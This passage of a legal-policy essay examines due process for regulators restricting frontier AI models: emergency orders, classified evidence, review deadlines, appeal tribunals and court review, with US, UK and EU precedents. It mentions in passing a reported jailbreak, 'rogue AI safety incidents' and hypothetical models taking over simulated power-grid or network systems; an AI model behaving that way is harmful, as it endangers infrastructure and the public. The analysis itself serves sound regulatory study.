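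In early December the Commission said it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Both companies would have a serious argument that the AI Act does not apply. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers told reporters that the exemption may cover these incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the investigation suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. This question should be settled before a decision, because evidence about the hacks won't resolve it.

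The Commission has so far used the mildest of its powers. In an open letter, several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked for full use of evaluations, withdrawals and fines, and for the capacity to check developers' claims about their compute and test results. Doing all this would require more staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the same experts would have to handle both careful notices and repeat tests.

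### When the evidence is classified

Suppose an intelligence agency finds that a model can break into a certain make of power-grid controller through an unfixed flaw. The agency can't publish the flaw, but the developer needs to know something about the test in order to answer the finding. Courts have developed several ways to handle this conflict.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) arose after Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered the company to sell. Ralls had met the committee and answered its questions, but it never learned what evidence worried the government. A federal appeals court held that Ralls should have received notice of the proposed action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to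 rebut that evidence. A 2026 ruling on the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic also dealt with a denial of notice.

Under *Ralls*, the developer of the hypothetical model would get any unclassified test reports, but it might get almost nothing if the whole finding is classified. An unclassified summary would help more. The agency could say, without naming the equipment, that the model took control of grid equipment in 14 of 25 attempts with its safeguards off and no human help. The developer could then run a similar test, though it still couldn't check whether the testers had accidentally given the model a hint.

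In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2011), a US appeals court held that the Treasury should have considered giving an Oregon charity an unclassified summary of the classified evidence against it, or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see that evidence. The Treasury had relied partly on this evidence to freeze the charity's assets. The court still found enough evidence to uphold the designation behind the freeze, so the assets stayed frozen.

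A judge can also read classified evidence without showing it to the other side. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), two Saudi pilots lost their US flying certificates because officials considered them security threats. An appeals court examined the classified evidence without showing it to them and upheld the decision. This kind of review protects a developer against a government that has no evidence or has described it falsely. It protects much less against a badly designed test, because a judge is unlikely to notice that a simulated controller was missing its password check, and the people who would notice cannot see the evidence.

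Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who can read the secret material, argue that the government should disclose more of it, and challenge the rest in a closed hearing. After reading it, the advocate generally cannot talk to the client about the case without permission. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which can amount to near house arrest, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. But in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court did not extend that guarantee to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. A company fighting a commercial restriction might be closer to the officer's position. It would also want its advocate to have a technical expert, but special advocates have long complained that they have no practical way to call their own evidence.

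These advocates usually appear once a case is in court, but British law can also require a hearing beforehand. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond. The government had persuaded the court to read a secret judgment in a closed session, and the judges found nothing in it that affected the result.

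EU law sets a higher minimum. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, challenged the EU's decision to freeze his assets after the United Nations linked him to al-Qaeda. In its 2013 *Kadi* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice required the authorities to give specific reasons for the freeze and to have evidence for at least one reason that was enough to justify it. They could withhold evidence from Kadi for security reasons, but they could rely on it only if the judges could see it. Kadi won because the authorities had not substantiated the allegations against him.

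*ZZ* (2013) concerned a French-Algerian man whom Britain had refused to readmit on security grounds while keeping much of its case secret. The same court held that he must at least learn the essence of the grounds against him, even if the evidence stayed secret. An AI provider could cite these judgments against the Commission. If officials restricted a model because they suspected foreign spies had gained access to it, they would have to tell the provider so. They could still withhold intercepted messages that might expose a source, but the court would then have to consider whether to give the messages less weight because the provider could not answer them.

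## Emergency orders and time limits

Some dangers are too urgent to wait for notice and reply, so the agency also needs the power to restrict a model first and hear the developer afterwards.

US courts accepted long ago that an emergency order can take effect before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded that a warehouse hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, so that they could destroy it. The Supreme Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover its losses if the inspectors were wrong. An AI developer usually has no such remedy, so it depends much more on getting a hearing soon after the order.

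*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) shows how a hearing can come too late to be useful. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because state law set no deadline for a hearing afterward and gave officials 30 days after that hearing to decide. The trainer could have served his whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

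In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed up to 90 days between a banker's suspension and a decision, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him. By the same logic, an agency could justify a longer wait if an independent evaluator had confirmed its finding than if the finding relied on one company's report.

### A rule for acting first

Suppose an agency has to decide today whether to shut down a model while it investigates. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm the model would do each day if it is, and *C* the daily cost of shutting down a model that turns out to be safe. Waiting a day costs an expected *pH*, and acting costs an expected (1 − *p*)*C*. The agency should therefore act at once when

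*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

In an invented example, *C* is $20 million. If a model could cut power to a large city, *H* might be $1 billion, and the threshold is 20/1,020, or about 2%. If a model mostly helps small-time fraudsters, *H* might be $5 million, and the threshold rises to 20/25, or 80%. The agency can stop the first model on weak evidence but needs to be fairly sure before stopping the second.

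A prompt hearing limits the damage from a wrongful order. At this rate, a wrongful order that lasted 19 days, as the June shutdown did, would cost $380 million, but only $100 million if a hearing ended it after 5 days. A hearing doesn't change the thresholds, because they compare one day's harm with one day's cost.

The judge can also make the wrong decision at the hearing. When *H* is $1 billion, wrongly lifting an order for one day does as much damage as wrongly keeping it for 50 days. A judge who is still unsure after five days might therefore narrow the order and set a second hearing instead of lifting it completely.

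The rule leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Shutting down a dangerous model also hurts its honest users. If the whole $20 million is lost either way, the threshold becomes *C*/*H*. That is still 2% for the blackout model, but 400% for the fraud model, so a complete shutdown of the fraud model is never worthwhile.
- Some harm is irreversible. If a thief copies the model's weights on Monday, an order on Tuesday won't get them back, so Monday's *H* has to include whatever the thief does later. A shutdown can also do lasting damage, for example if a customer signs a two-year contract with a rival in the first week.
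- *H* should count only the harm that attackers couldn't do with another model. On Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak, *H* was close to zero, however certain officials were that the jailbreak worked.
- Nobody knows *p* exactly. If one expert puts it at 1% and another at 10%, they disagree about whether to stop the blackout model. If they say 20% and 60%, they can leave the fraud model running without settling their disagreement.

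Officials may also exaggerate *p*, because the public will blame them more readily for a blackout than for a software company's lost sales. A legislature can't remove that incentive, but it can require officials to write down their reasons and defend them within days.

### What the order should contain

A statute would probably express the danger threshold in words. *Emergency authority*, a section of the U.S. Code on railways, lets the Transportation Secretary act immediately against an unsafe condition that creates an emergency involving a hazard of death, injury or significant harm to the environment. An AI statute could similarly name the outcomes it is meant to prevent, such as deaths or the loss of power or water to a city. It should also require the agency to explain why it can't wait for a reply, since a serious danger may still be months away.

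The word "imminent" does not by itself limit emergency orders to violations that are about to happen. The US Commerce Department can issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from exporting, to prevent an "imminent" violation of export law. But under *Temporary denials* in the eCFR, the official online code of federal regulations, a violation can be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood", so the department doesn't have to know when it will happen.

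eCFR's *Orders* lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. If an AI statute also made wilfulness sufficient, an agency could immediately shut down a harmless model because its developer had deliberately filed a report late.

A named senior official should sign the emergency order and take responsibility for it. To get an export denial order, the department's investigators have to ask an Assistant Secretary, so at least two people must agree. Seniority alone doesn't guarantee much care, since a Cabinet secretary signed the June letter.

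The official should choose the narrowest restriction that deals with the danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, *H* is $5 million, and blocking hacking-related requests would prevent 90% of the harm and cost only $2 million a day if the alarm is false. The expected daily cost is $2.5 million for doing nothing, $10 million for a complete shutdown, and $1.25 million for the block, including the harm it fails to prevent. For the blackout model, with *H* at $1 billion, the same block would leave an expected $50 million of harm a day, so the shutdown is the narrowest restriction that works.

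The order should also explain how the developer can get it lifted. Railway emergency orders must set out the standards and procedures for obtaining relief. An AI order could end when the reported jailbreak, and 500 rewordings of it, succeed less than 1% of the time. The agency would have to run that test within 48 hours of receiving a patch. The developer would know what to build, and officials couldn't keep adding conditions.

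Finally, the order should expire automatically. Temporary denial orders last at most 180 days, but the department can renew them repeatedly, for up to a year at a time if the company seems to keep breaking the rules. The department must normally request a renewal at least 20 days before the order expires, and the company can oppose it and ask for a hearing. This procedure is sensible, but a market-leading AI model could become obsolete within the first 180 days, before any renewal.

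US surface-mining law has a shorter limit of 30 days, after which an order to stop mining expires unless the government holds a public hearing at or near the mine. Officials must decide within five days whether to grant temporary relief from an order. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the power to issue these orders without a prior hearing, noting that the law set specific standards and provided prompt review.

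Some dangers last much longer than 30 days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and kept it grounded until November 2020. A plane like that should not return to the air just because a deadline has passed. But after the first few weeks, the agency has had time to give notice, disclose its evidence and hear the manufacturer, so it can replace the emergency order with an ordinary one.

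### How quickly someone checks the order

The four powers in this table give very different protection to a company that thinks the agency is wrong.

| Power | When the agency can act before a hearing | First ruling | If the company wins | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation certificates | An air-safety emergency | Within 5 days of a petition | The order stops during the appeal | The appeal must end within 60 days |
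| US nuclear orders | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful | "Expeditiously" | The order continues until the Commission rules | None |
| US export denials | An imminent violation | Within 10 working days, then 5 more for a final decision | The Under Secretary can still reject the ruling | 180 days, renewable |
| EU antitrust interim measures | Never; the company replies first | Depends on the court | The court can suspend or annul the order | A stated period, renewable |

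Aviation has the fastest review. When the FAA suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to decide whether an emergency exists. According to the U.S. Code (2020), the Board must rule on that question within 5 days and finish the appeal within 60. NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* adds that the full hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination, must be completed within 30 days unless the holder waives the deadline.

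However, the five-day review relies on written submissions, and the regulation published by FindLaw requires the judge to assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true. Both sides can submit evidence about whether there is an emergency. In an AI case, the judge might have to accept a regulator's allegation that a model took over a simulated network in 12 of 20 attempts. The developer could probably argue that other models do the same, because that affects the urgency, but it would probably have to wait for the full hearing to show that the grading was faulty. An AI statute could adopt the five-day deadline without requiring the judge to assume the allegations are true, since a quick look at the transcripts might settle whether the grading was sound.

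The deadline for petitioning would also need to change. The NTSB's 48-hour deadline, which it can't extend, is manageable for a pilot who knows what happened on a flight, but a developer may first have to work out which of its users' prompts the agency is worried about.

Nuclear procedure handles the burden of proof better. According to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), a company that challenges an order's immediate effect must first produce evidence that the order is poorly founded. The agency's staff must then persuade the presiding officer that "adequate evidence" supports the order and its urgency.

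The regulator would have to prove that its evidence reaches the statutory threshold, but that threshold can be lower than "more likely than not". For the blackout model, a 2% chance of danger was enough. Similarly, *Interim Measures in Antitrust Investigations* (2022), a note from the European Union to the OECD, explains that the European Commission can impose interim measures without showing that a company has probably broken the law. The Commission needs a case that looks serious at first sight, and it can consider the strength of that case when it assesses urgency.

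The nuclear process does much worse on speed. The staff has five days to respond to a challenge, but the presiding officer has no fixed deadline and can't suspend the order in the meantime. Even if the officer decides the order should not have taken effect immediately, it remains in force until the Commission rules. This caution makes sense for a reactor, where one mistake could contaminate a region for decades, but it would be excessive for a chatbot with a flaw in one feature.

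A company under an export denial order can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within the executive branch. The bureau replies within 7 days, and the judge makes a recommendation within 10 working days of the appeal. The Under Secretary, who heads the bureau that asked for the order, then makes the final decision within 5 more working days. The appeal can therefore take up to about three weeks, slightly longer than the June shutdown.

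Still, this procedure gives a company accused of smuggling chips more protection than Anthropic got from the letter it received. The department must publish a denial order, describe the violation it wants to prevent and explain why it didn't hold a hearing. To use such an order against Anthropic in June, the department would have had to show that the company was likely to break export law.

### When the hearing comes first

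Under EU antitrust law, the European Commission can act quickly while still giving the company a chance to be heard. Before ordering interim measures, it must send the company its objections, give it access to the file, let it reply in writing and hold an oral hearing if the company asks for one. In its case against the chipmaker Broadcom, the Commission sent objections on June 26, 2019 and issued interim measures on October 16, less than four months later. In exceptionally urgent cases, it can shorten the deadlines in this procedure to as little as a week.

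The European Commission's second interim measures order since the power became part of EU legislation in 2003 concerned AI. In October 2025 Meta banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface, and it later readmitted them for a fee. The Commission sent objections in February 2026 and more in April, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). On June 9, nearly eight months after the ban, it gave Meta five working days to restore free access. That may be quick enough to stop a rival from losing its customers, but it would be far too slow if a model were helping people break into power stations.

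The Meta order also has a weak time limit. Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that it lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and that the investigation has no deadline. Greece's antitrust authority, by contrast, must decide the main case within 12 months of imposing interim measures and can extend that deadline once by another 12 months, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2024). An AI statute could similarly make an emergency order lapse unless the agency starts ordinary proceedings within, say, two weeks.

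Hearing the company first doesn't guarantee a sound decision. In 2001 the European Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health. An EU court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the legal case for them, and the Commission eventually withdrew them, as Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* recounts.

Some national authorities have a faster procedure for rare, urgent cases. Italy's authority can impose provisional measures without a hearing in extreme urgency, and Portugal's can postpone the hearing and access to the file until after it has imposed the measures. EU law requires member states to provide an expedited appeal against interim measures. For AI, a legislature could similarly require prior notice as the normal procedure and allow immediate orders only for dangers that would arise within days.

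### Starting and stopping a review clock

Most reviews of new models won't involve an emergency. The developer wants to release a model, the agency wants time to test it, and both need to know what happens if the tests aren't finished. Governments have long dealt with this problem when reviewing mergers and foreign investments.

| Review | When the clock starts | Basic period | What can extend it | If the government stays silent |
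|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | When the agencies have complete filings | 30 days | A "second request" for information, until 30 days after both companies comply | The companies can merge, but the agencies can still sue |
| EU mergers | The working day after a complete filing | 25 working days | Offers of remedies, or an in-depth review of 90 to 125 working days | The merger counts as approved |
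| US foreign investment | When the committee accepts the notice | 45 days | A 45-day investigation, sometimes 15 more, then 15 for the president | The investor gets no protection from later action |
| French foreign investment | When the application is complete | 30 working days | A second stage of 45 working days | The application counts as refused |

The periods for US mergers apply to most deals, though cash tender offers have shorter ones.

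A review can take much longer than its official time limit. Companies planning a large EU merger often spend months discussing a draft filing with the Commission, because the 25-day review period won't start if the Commission declares the filing incomplete. An AI agency could similarly delay a review by asking for one more document. To prevent this, the statute could list what the developer must submit, such as access to the model and its safety tests, and give the agency two working days to identify anything missing. After that, the review period would start automatically.

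Models also change during a review. Testers can carry on if the developer fixes a spelling error in the model's instructions on day 20, but their results may no longer apply if it trains the model on a new set of hacking problems. The statute should therefore restart the clock only for changes that could affect the tests, and let someone outside the testing team settle disputes about which changes qualify.

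In EU merger reviews, the Commission can stop the clock when a company fails to supply information it has demanded. It would be fair for an AI agency to do the same when a developer withholds a model version or cuts off the testers' access. A shortage of testers shouldn't stop the clock, because the developer can't do anything about it and the agency would have less reason to hire more testers if it could pause the review instead.

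Companies sometimes agree to extend a regulator's deadline. When CFIUS, the US foreign-investment committee, runs out of time, it can let the parties withdraw their notice and file again, which starts a new review. Nippon Steel did this in September 2024 while trying to buy U.S. Steel, which moved the decision past the presidential election. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June under a security agreement. Refiling can help both sides if they are close to a solution. But an investor that expects the president to block its deal has little choice but to refile, and a developer in a voluntary 30-day review could face the same pressure. A statute could cap the total review time, including any extensions the developer agrees to.

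### What silence should mean

If the model can go on sale when the time limit expires, mistakes will tend to favour release. A slow or understaffed agency will miss some dangerous models, and a developer might make this more likely by sending 10,000 pages of test results in the last week. The agency has to find enough staff, start with the most serious risks and decide whether its evidence is strong enough to justify using a legal power.

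If the model stays restricted, mistakes will tend to favour delay. The agency can leave a difficult file unfinished without ever deciding that the model is dangerous. Being able to delay also gives the agency a great deal of bargaining power. A developer that loses $20 million for each day of delay, and expects another 30 days of review, would rationally accept conditions costing up to $600 million to launch today. The agency could obtain those conditions without any evidence that they were necessary.

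If a model can be released by default once the review deadline passes, a developer asked on day 29 for two more weeks can refuse and launch the next day. To get the extension, the agency has to show the developer something worrying or offer something in return, such as a narrower set of tests. The developer has less leverage if the agency can use an emergency power whenever it likes, which is another reason to define that power tightly.

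Under the US system for reviewing foreign investment, the government can order a deal undone years after it closes if the deal was never cleared. ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without asking the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to review the purchase, and merged the app into TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to undo the purchase. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could launch its model but would have trouble promising customers that the model would still be available the next year.

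France's rule lets a company treat the minister's silence as a refusal and challenge it in court, which is an advantage even if the rule looks harsh. A US developer whose voluntary review drags on may have no decision to challenge.

The arithmetic used for emergency orders can also help to choose a default for when testing runs past its time limit. Suppose the threshold for holding a model back is a 2% chance of serious danger. If the tests are late because the testers were busy, and they have found nothing worrying, the chance might be 1%, and the model should go on sale. If the tests are late because the model broke into part of a power-grid simulation, the chance might be 10%, and the agency should hold the model back. A default that ignores the reason for the delay will get one of these cases wrong.

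Under US railway law, if a company challenges an emergency order and the review isn't finished within 30 days, the order lapses unless the Transportation Secretary decides in writing that the emergency still exists. An AI statute could likewise let an emergency order on a model lapse at the deadline unless a named official signed a statement of what the testers had found, what they still had to check, and why two more weeks would be enough. The agency could use that extension only once, and the developer could challenge it.

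Published weights may need the opposite default, because nobody can recall them if the late results are bad. A legislature could require written clearance before publication, but only for models that a public screen had flagged as potentially dangerous. The developer should be able to treat a missed deadline as a refusal, as in France, and appeal the next day.

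## Choosing who hears an appeal and what they may decide

A developer may be able to appeal a decision to the agency that made it, to an independent officer inside that agency, or to an expert tribunal, a specialist court whose members include people who know the industry. Appeals to ordinary courts usually come later.

| Who hears the appeal | Independence | Technical knowledge | Likely speed | Power to change the decision |
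|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agency | Low | High, and it still has the test equipment | Days or weeks | Full |
| An independent officer or panel inside the agency | Moderate, if the agency's head can't overrule or dismiss them | Good, with a separate technical adviser | Weeks | Depends on the statute; some can only recommend |
| An expert tribunal | High | Good, if some members have run such tests | Usually months, but days in an emergency | Can replace the decision in a merits appeal, or only annul it if limited to legality |

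### One disputed test

Suppose a statute lets a regulator restrict any model that gives attackers "material help". The regulator asks 40 computing students to break into a practice network. Twelve of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with 5 of the 20 who have only a search engine. The regulator bans the model. The developer objects that the second group should have had a rival's model that anyone can already use. In the developer's own trial, 10 of 20 students succeeded with the rival's model.

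If the developer asks the regulator to reconsider, the testers could add a third group with the rival model and have an answer within a week or two. Reconsideration works well for plain mistakes, such as testing the wrong version. But the testers may be reluctant to admit that they chose the wrong comparison, particularly if their director has already defended the ban in public. A provider that asks the European Commission for a reassessment has the same problem.

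An officer who had no part in the ban could order the same trial and would have less to lose from the result. Britain does something similar with mergers. *Standard of appeal under the SMS regime* (Egerton-Doyle and Ravichandran, 2023) explains that staff at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) make the first decision, and independent panel members take over if the case needs a deeper investigation.

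A tribunal that could review only legality would start with the statute. If "material help" means help beyond what attackers can already get, the regulator used the wrong comparison and the tribunal would annul the ban. If the statute lets the regulator choose the comparison, the tribunal would check whether the regulator had considered the developer's trial and had a rational reason to reject it, such as expecting the rival to tighten its safeguards soon. The ban would then stand, even if every member would have chosen the other comparison. If the regulator had ignored the trial, the tribunal would send the case back, and the regulator could impose the same ban with better reasons.

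In a merits appeal, the tribunal could question both sides' testers and decide for itself which comparison was better. It might replace the ban with a rule limiting access to vetted customers. In most competition appeals, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal can make any decision the regulator could have made, according to its *About the Tribunal*.

Questioning experts is a slow way to settle a dispute that another trial could resolve. Britain has also used a model in which a regulator refers a disputed proposal to a second public body. *Streamlining Regulatory and Competition Appeals* (2013), a consultation by the UK business department (BIS), explains that this body reconsiders the matter on its merits and decides for itself what evidence to gather. For AI, a second testing institute could run the trial with all three groups and give the tribunal the result.

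### Why Britain narrowed telecoms appeals

Until 2017, companies could appeal most telecoms decisions by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, to the Competition Appeal Tribunal on the merits. The government had been considering a change since 2010. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills estimated that companies had appealed about one in eight of Ofcom's decisions between 2008 and 2012, and that they were more likely to appeal the important ones. In those years Ofcom made nine price-control decisions and faced seven price-control appeals.

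In its assessment of the reform, *Ofcom Appeals* (2016), the culture department (DCMS) argued that merits appeals were slow and costly, involved extensive cross-examination of experts, and made consumers wait for the benefits of Ofcom's decisions. It also thought Britain had gone further than it needed to, because EU law required only that appeals take the merits "duly into account".

The same document covers 24 appeals between 2011 and April 2016, of which 14 reached a decision. Ofcom won 9 of these outright, and companies partly won the other 5. Companies withdrew 4 of the remaining appeals, and 6 were unfinished or on hold. The department's legal advisers identified four rulings since 2007, all on price controls, that might have been decided differently under a legality standard.

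The Competition Appeal Tribunal had opposed the change. In its response to the consultation, *Streamlining Regulatory and Competition Appeals* (2013), it said that its merits appeals were not complete retrials, but that they had exposed serious errors that a narrower review might have missed. It expected regulators to take less care if they faced less scrutiny.

It also pointed out that a merits appeal can let a regulator's decision stand despite a procedural flaw. In a 2012 case brought by TalkTalk, the tribunal found that the merits hearing had cured a flaw in Ofcom's procedure. An AI regulator might similarly forget to send a developer its transcripts before restricting a dangerous model. A merits tribunal could hear the developer's answer to them and keep the restriction. A tribunal limited to reviewing legality would probably have to annul it, and the model might go back online while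 the regulator started again. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting the tribunal delay the annulment, as the EU court did in the Meta and TikTok fee cases.

Since the *Digital Economy Act 2017*, the tribunal now applies judicial review principles to most Ofcom appeals, and can only dismiss the appeal or annul the decision and send it back. Parliament later narrowed review further for certain telecoms security decisions. The current law, *Part 2 Networks, services and the radio spectrum*, requires the tribunal to decide those appeals "without taking any special account of the merits". Those security decisions are probably the Ofcom decisions most like an order restricting an AI model.

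### How much time the narrower standard saves

BIS found that between 2008 and 2012, merits appeals took about 11 months on average, with 6 days of hearings, and legality reviews took about 4 months, with 1.5 days of hearings. BIS cautioned that many of the legality reviews involved mergers, which the parties want to settle quickly.

The tribunal thought merger cases explained most of the difference in duration between legality reviews and merits appeals. Companies had four weeks to challenge a merger decision instead of the usual two months, and the tribunal scheduled those cases faster. Other legality reviews took 11 months, the same as merits appeals. BIS had also included two exceptional sets of merits appeals, with hearings of 37 and 29 days, and had counted 25 separate construction appeals as one. With those corrections, hearings averaged 2.54 days on the merits and 2.38 on legality.

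*Standard of review for the CMA's DMU*, by the law firm Linklaters, compares how long legality reviews of four market investigations and seven merits appeals in competition cases took to reach a final decision. Linklaters favours a broader standard than judicial review. The court stage averaged 296 days for legality reviews and 354 for merits appeals. But the regulator had to reconsider three of the four market investigations, which raised the average total for legality reviews to 541 days. Linklaters gives a figure of 333 days for merits appeals.

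That comparison is unfair because the 333-day merits average excludes the one merits case that also went back to the regulator. That case, which concerned the drug companies Pfizer and Flynn, took 1,984 days, and including it raises the average to 569 days. Among the cases that did not go back, the single legality case took 308 days and the six merits cases averaged 333, so the choice of standard made little difference to how long they took.

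Sending a case back made a large difference. In the three market investigations it added about 350 days on average, while legality review saved only 58 days in court. If a merits tribunal could settle every case itself, legality review would be faster overall only when the regulator has to reconsider fewer than

58 / 350 ≈ 17%

of cases, or about one in six. These samples are tiny, and the Pfizer case shows that a merits tribunal sometimes lacks the evidence to finish the job. All of the averages are also too long for a frontier model, so an AI statute would need its own deadline for rulings under either standard.

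A company that wins an appeal on legality may gain little besides time. Egerton-Doyle and Ravichandran of Linklaters reported in 2023 that when the tribunal sent a merger case back, the CMA had never changed its conclusion about whether the merger harmed competition.

### Fines on the merits, other decisions on legality

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA impose rules on the most powerful technology companies. The companies can appeal fines on the merits, but the tribunal reviews most other decisions only for legality.

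Viscount Camrose, a minister, defended this split in the House of Lords in January 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate* (2024), he said that fines depend on facts about what a company has done, whereas the CMA's other decisions are expert judgements about the future. Fines also come after the CMA has imposed the rules that protect everyone else.

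Lord Clement-Jones and others feared that a company appealing a fine would reopen the decisions behind it. He also said that big technology companies used litigation strategically. Camrose replied that an appeal against a fine would not reopen the question of whether the company had broken the rules. The Lords voted in March to change the appeals standard, but the final Act kept merits appeals for fines.

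The competition lawyer Damien Geradin told a UK parliamentary committee that companies would have less reason to help the CMA write sensible rules if they could appeal on the merits. He also expected reviews limited to legality to be shorter, but said he had no statistics. Egerton-Doyle and Ravichandran answered that the CMA's decisions stay in force during an appeal, so companies can't delay the rules simply by appealing.

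The same split would work badly for frontier AI. A developer could have a tribunal reconsider a £5 million fine but not a ban that cost it £500 million. Camrose's distinction between facts and forecasts is more useful if the legislature applies it to each issue in a case. A tribunal could decide for itself whether 12 of 20 students broke into the network, and leave the regulator to judge how much risk the public should accept. The choice of comparison group would still be hard to classify, so the statute should specify what "material help" is measured against.

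British law already limits how companies can challenge some national security decisions. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can appeal fines on the merits but can challenge a blocked investment only by judicial review (Hamilton and Padley, 2025, *Challenging regulatory decisions*). Much of such a case may take place in private, with special advocates.

### Asking the FTC to withdraw its own demand

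In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Each was 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

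A company that objects to such a demand can ask the FTC's commissioners to withdraw or narrow it by filing a petition to quash. The company must first discuss its objections with the FTC's staff. It must file within 20 days or by the compliance date, whichever is earlier, unless the staff allow more time. It might argue that the demand is too vague, would cost too much to answer or concerns something outside the FTC's powers. Filing pauses the deadline for the disputed parts, but the company still has to answer the rest.

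When a company petitions the FTC against a demand, the commissioners are judging their own agency's demand, and one of them will have signed it. The company often has a better chance of narrowing the demand in talks with FTC staff. If the commissioners reject the petition and the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company should file the petition even if it expects to lose, because a court may refuse to hear objections the company never raised with the FTC.

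News reports on the demands mention no petition from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models, and that the company would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC normally publishes petitions and its rulings on them, so a challenge would probably become public. However, the staff may have given the companies extra time to file.

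The only question in a petition would be whether the companies must hand over the information. They could not use the petition to establish that their safeguards were adequate.

### Setting up an appeal body

Filing deadlines have to be short but still give the developer time to examine the evidence. Investors have 28 days to challenge a British national-security decision. An AI developer could file a one-page notice within five days and its full case two weeks after receiving the regulator's transcripts. If the regulator sent the transcripts late, the developer would get more time.

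The tribunal can hear urgent cases very quickly. It once heard a challenge by the supermarket chain Sainsbury's about one working day after the company filed it. But the tribunal warned in 2013 that such speed requires large legal teams working long hours, which small companies and regulators may not be able to afford. A startup could reasonably ask for a slower timetable, but a restriction on its model might then stay in force longer.

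Under the 2024 Act, an appeal suspends a fine automatically, but other decisions remain in force unless the tribunal orders otherwise. This rule also suits AI, because the government can repay a fine with interest but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital. The tribunal should still decide within days whether to suspend a restriction.

Finding members would be difficult. The Competition Appeal Tribunal combines judges with specialists from other fields, and an AI panel would need people who have tested models' hacking abilities. Many of these people work for a developer or the government, or own shares in an AI company. There may also be too few appeals each year to keep a separate tribunal busy. Adding a part-time group of AI specialists to an existing tribunal, with security clearances arranged in advance, would be cheaper. The regulator should have no say in choosing the specialists.

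The legislature also has to decide who can appeal. The 2024 Act lets anyone with a "sufficient interest" challenge a decision, including a decision not to act. Under a similar rule, a hospital could challenge a regulator that it thought had wrongly cleared a dangerous model, but legality review might not help it much. The health insurer AXA PPP lost a challenge of this kind because the tribunal gave the regulator wide discretion over which problems to pursue. In a merits appeal, the tribunal may be able to act where the regulator did not. In *VIP Communications Limited* (2007), the Competition Appeal Tribunal held that it could find a breach of competition law itself, even though Ofcom had not taken the formal steps needed to make such a finding.

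The tribunal should publish its rulings, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help attackers. If a ruling required regulators to compare a new model with those already available, the next developer could run that comparison before release. In urgent cases, the tribunal could announce the result at once and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

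## Taking a regulator to court

A developer that loses before a tribunal, or has no tribunal to go to, can still ask a court to review the decision. The judge has to settle several preliminary questions first, and a developer with a good argument about its model can lose on one of these before the judge considers that argument.

### Is there a final decision?

US courts review only final agency action, but an agency can't avoid review just by staying open to discussion. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to undo building work on land it considered a protected wetland or face fines of up to $75,000 a day. The agency argued that the order wasn't final because it had invited the couple to discuss it informally. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that they could sue immediately. By the same reasoning, Lutnick's June letter was probably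 final, even though it applied only "until further notice" and officials kept negotiating.

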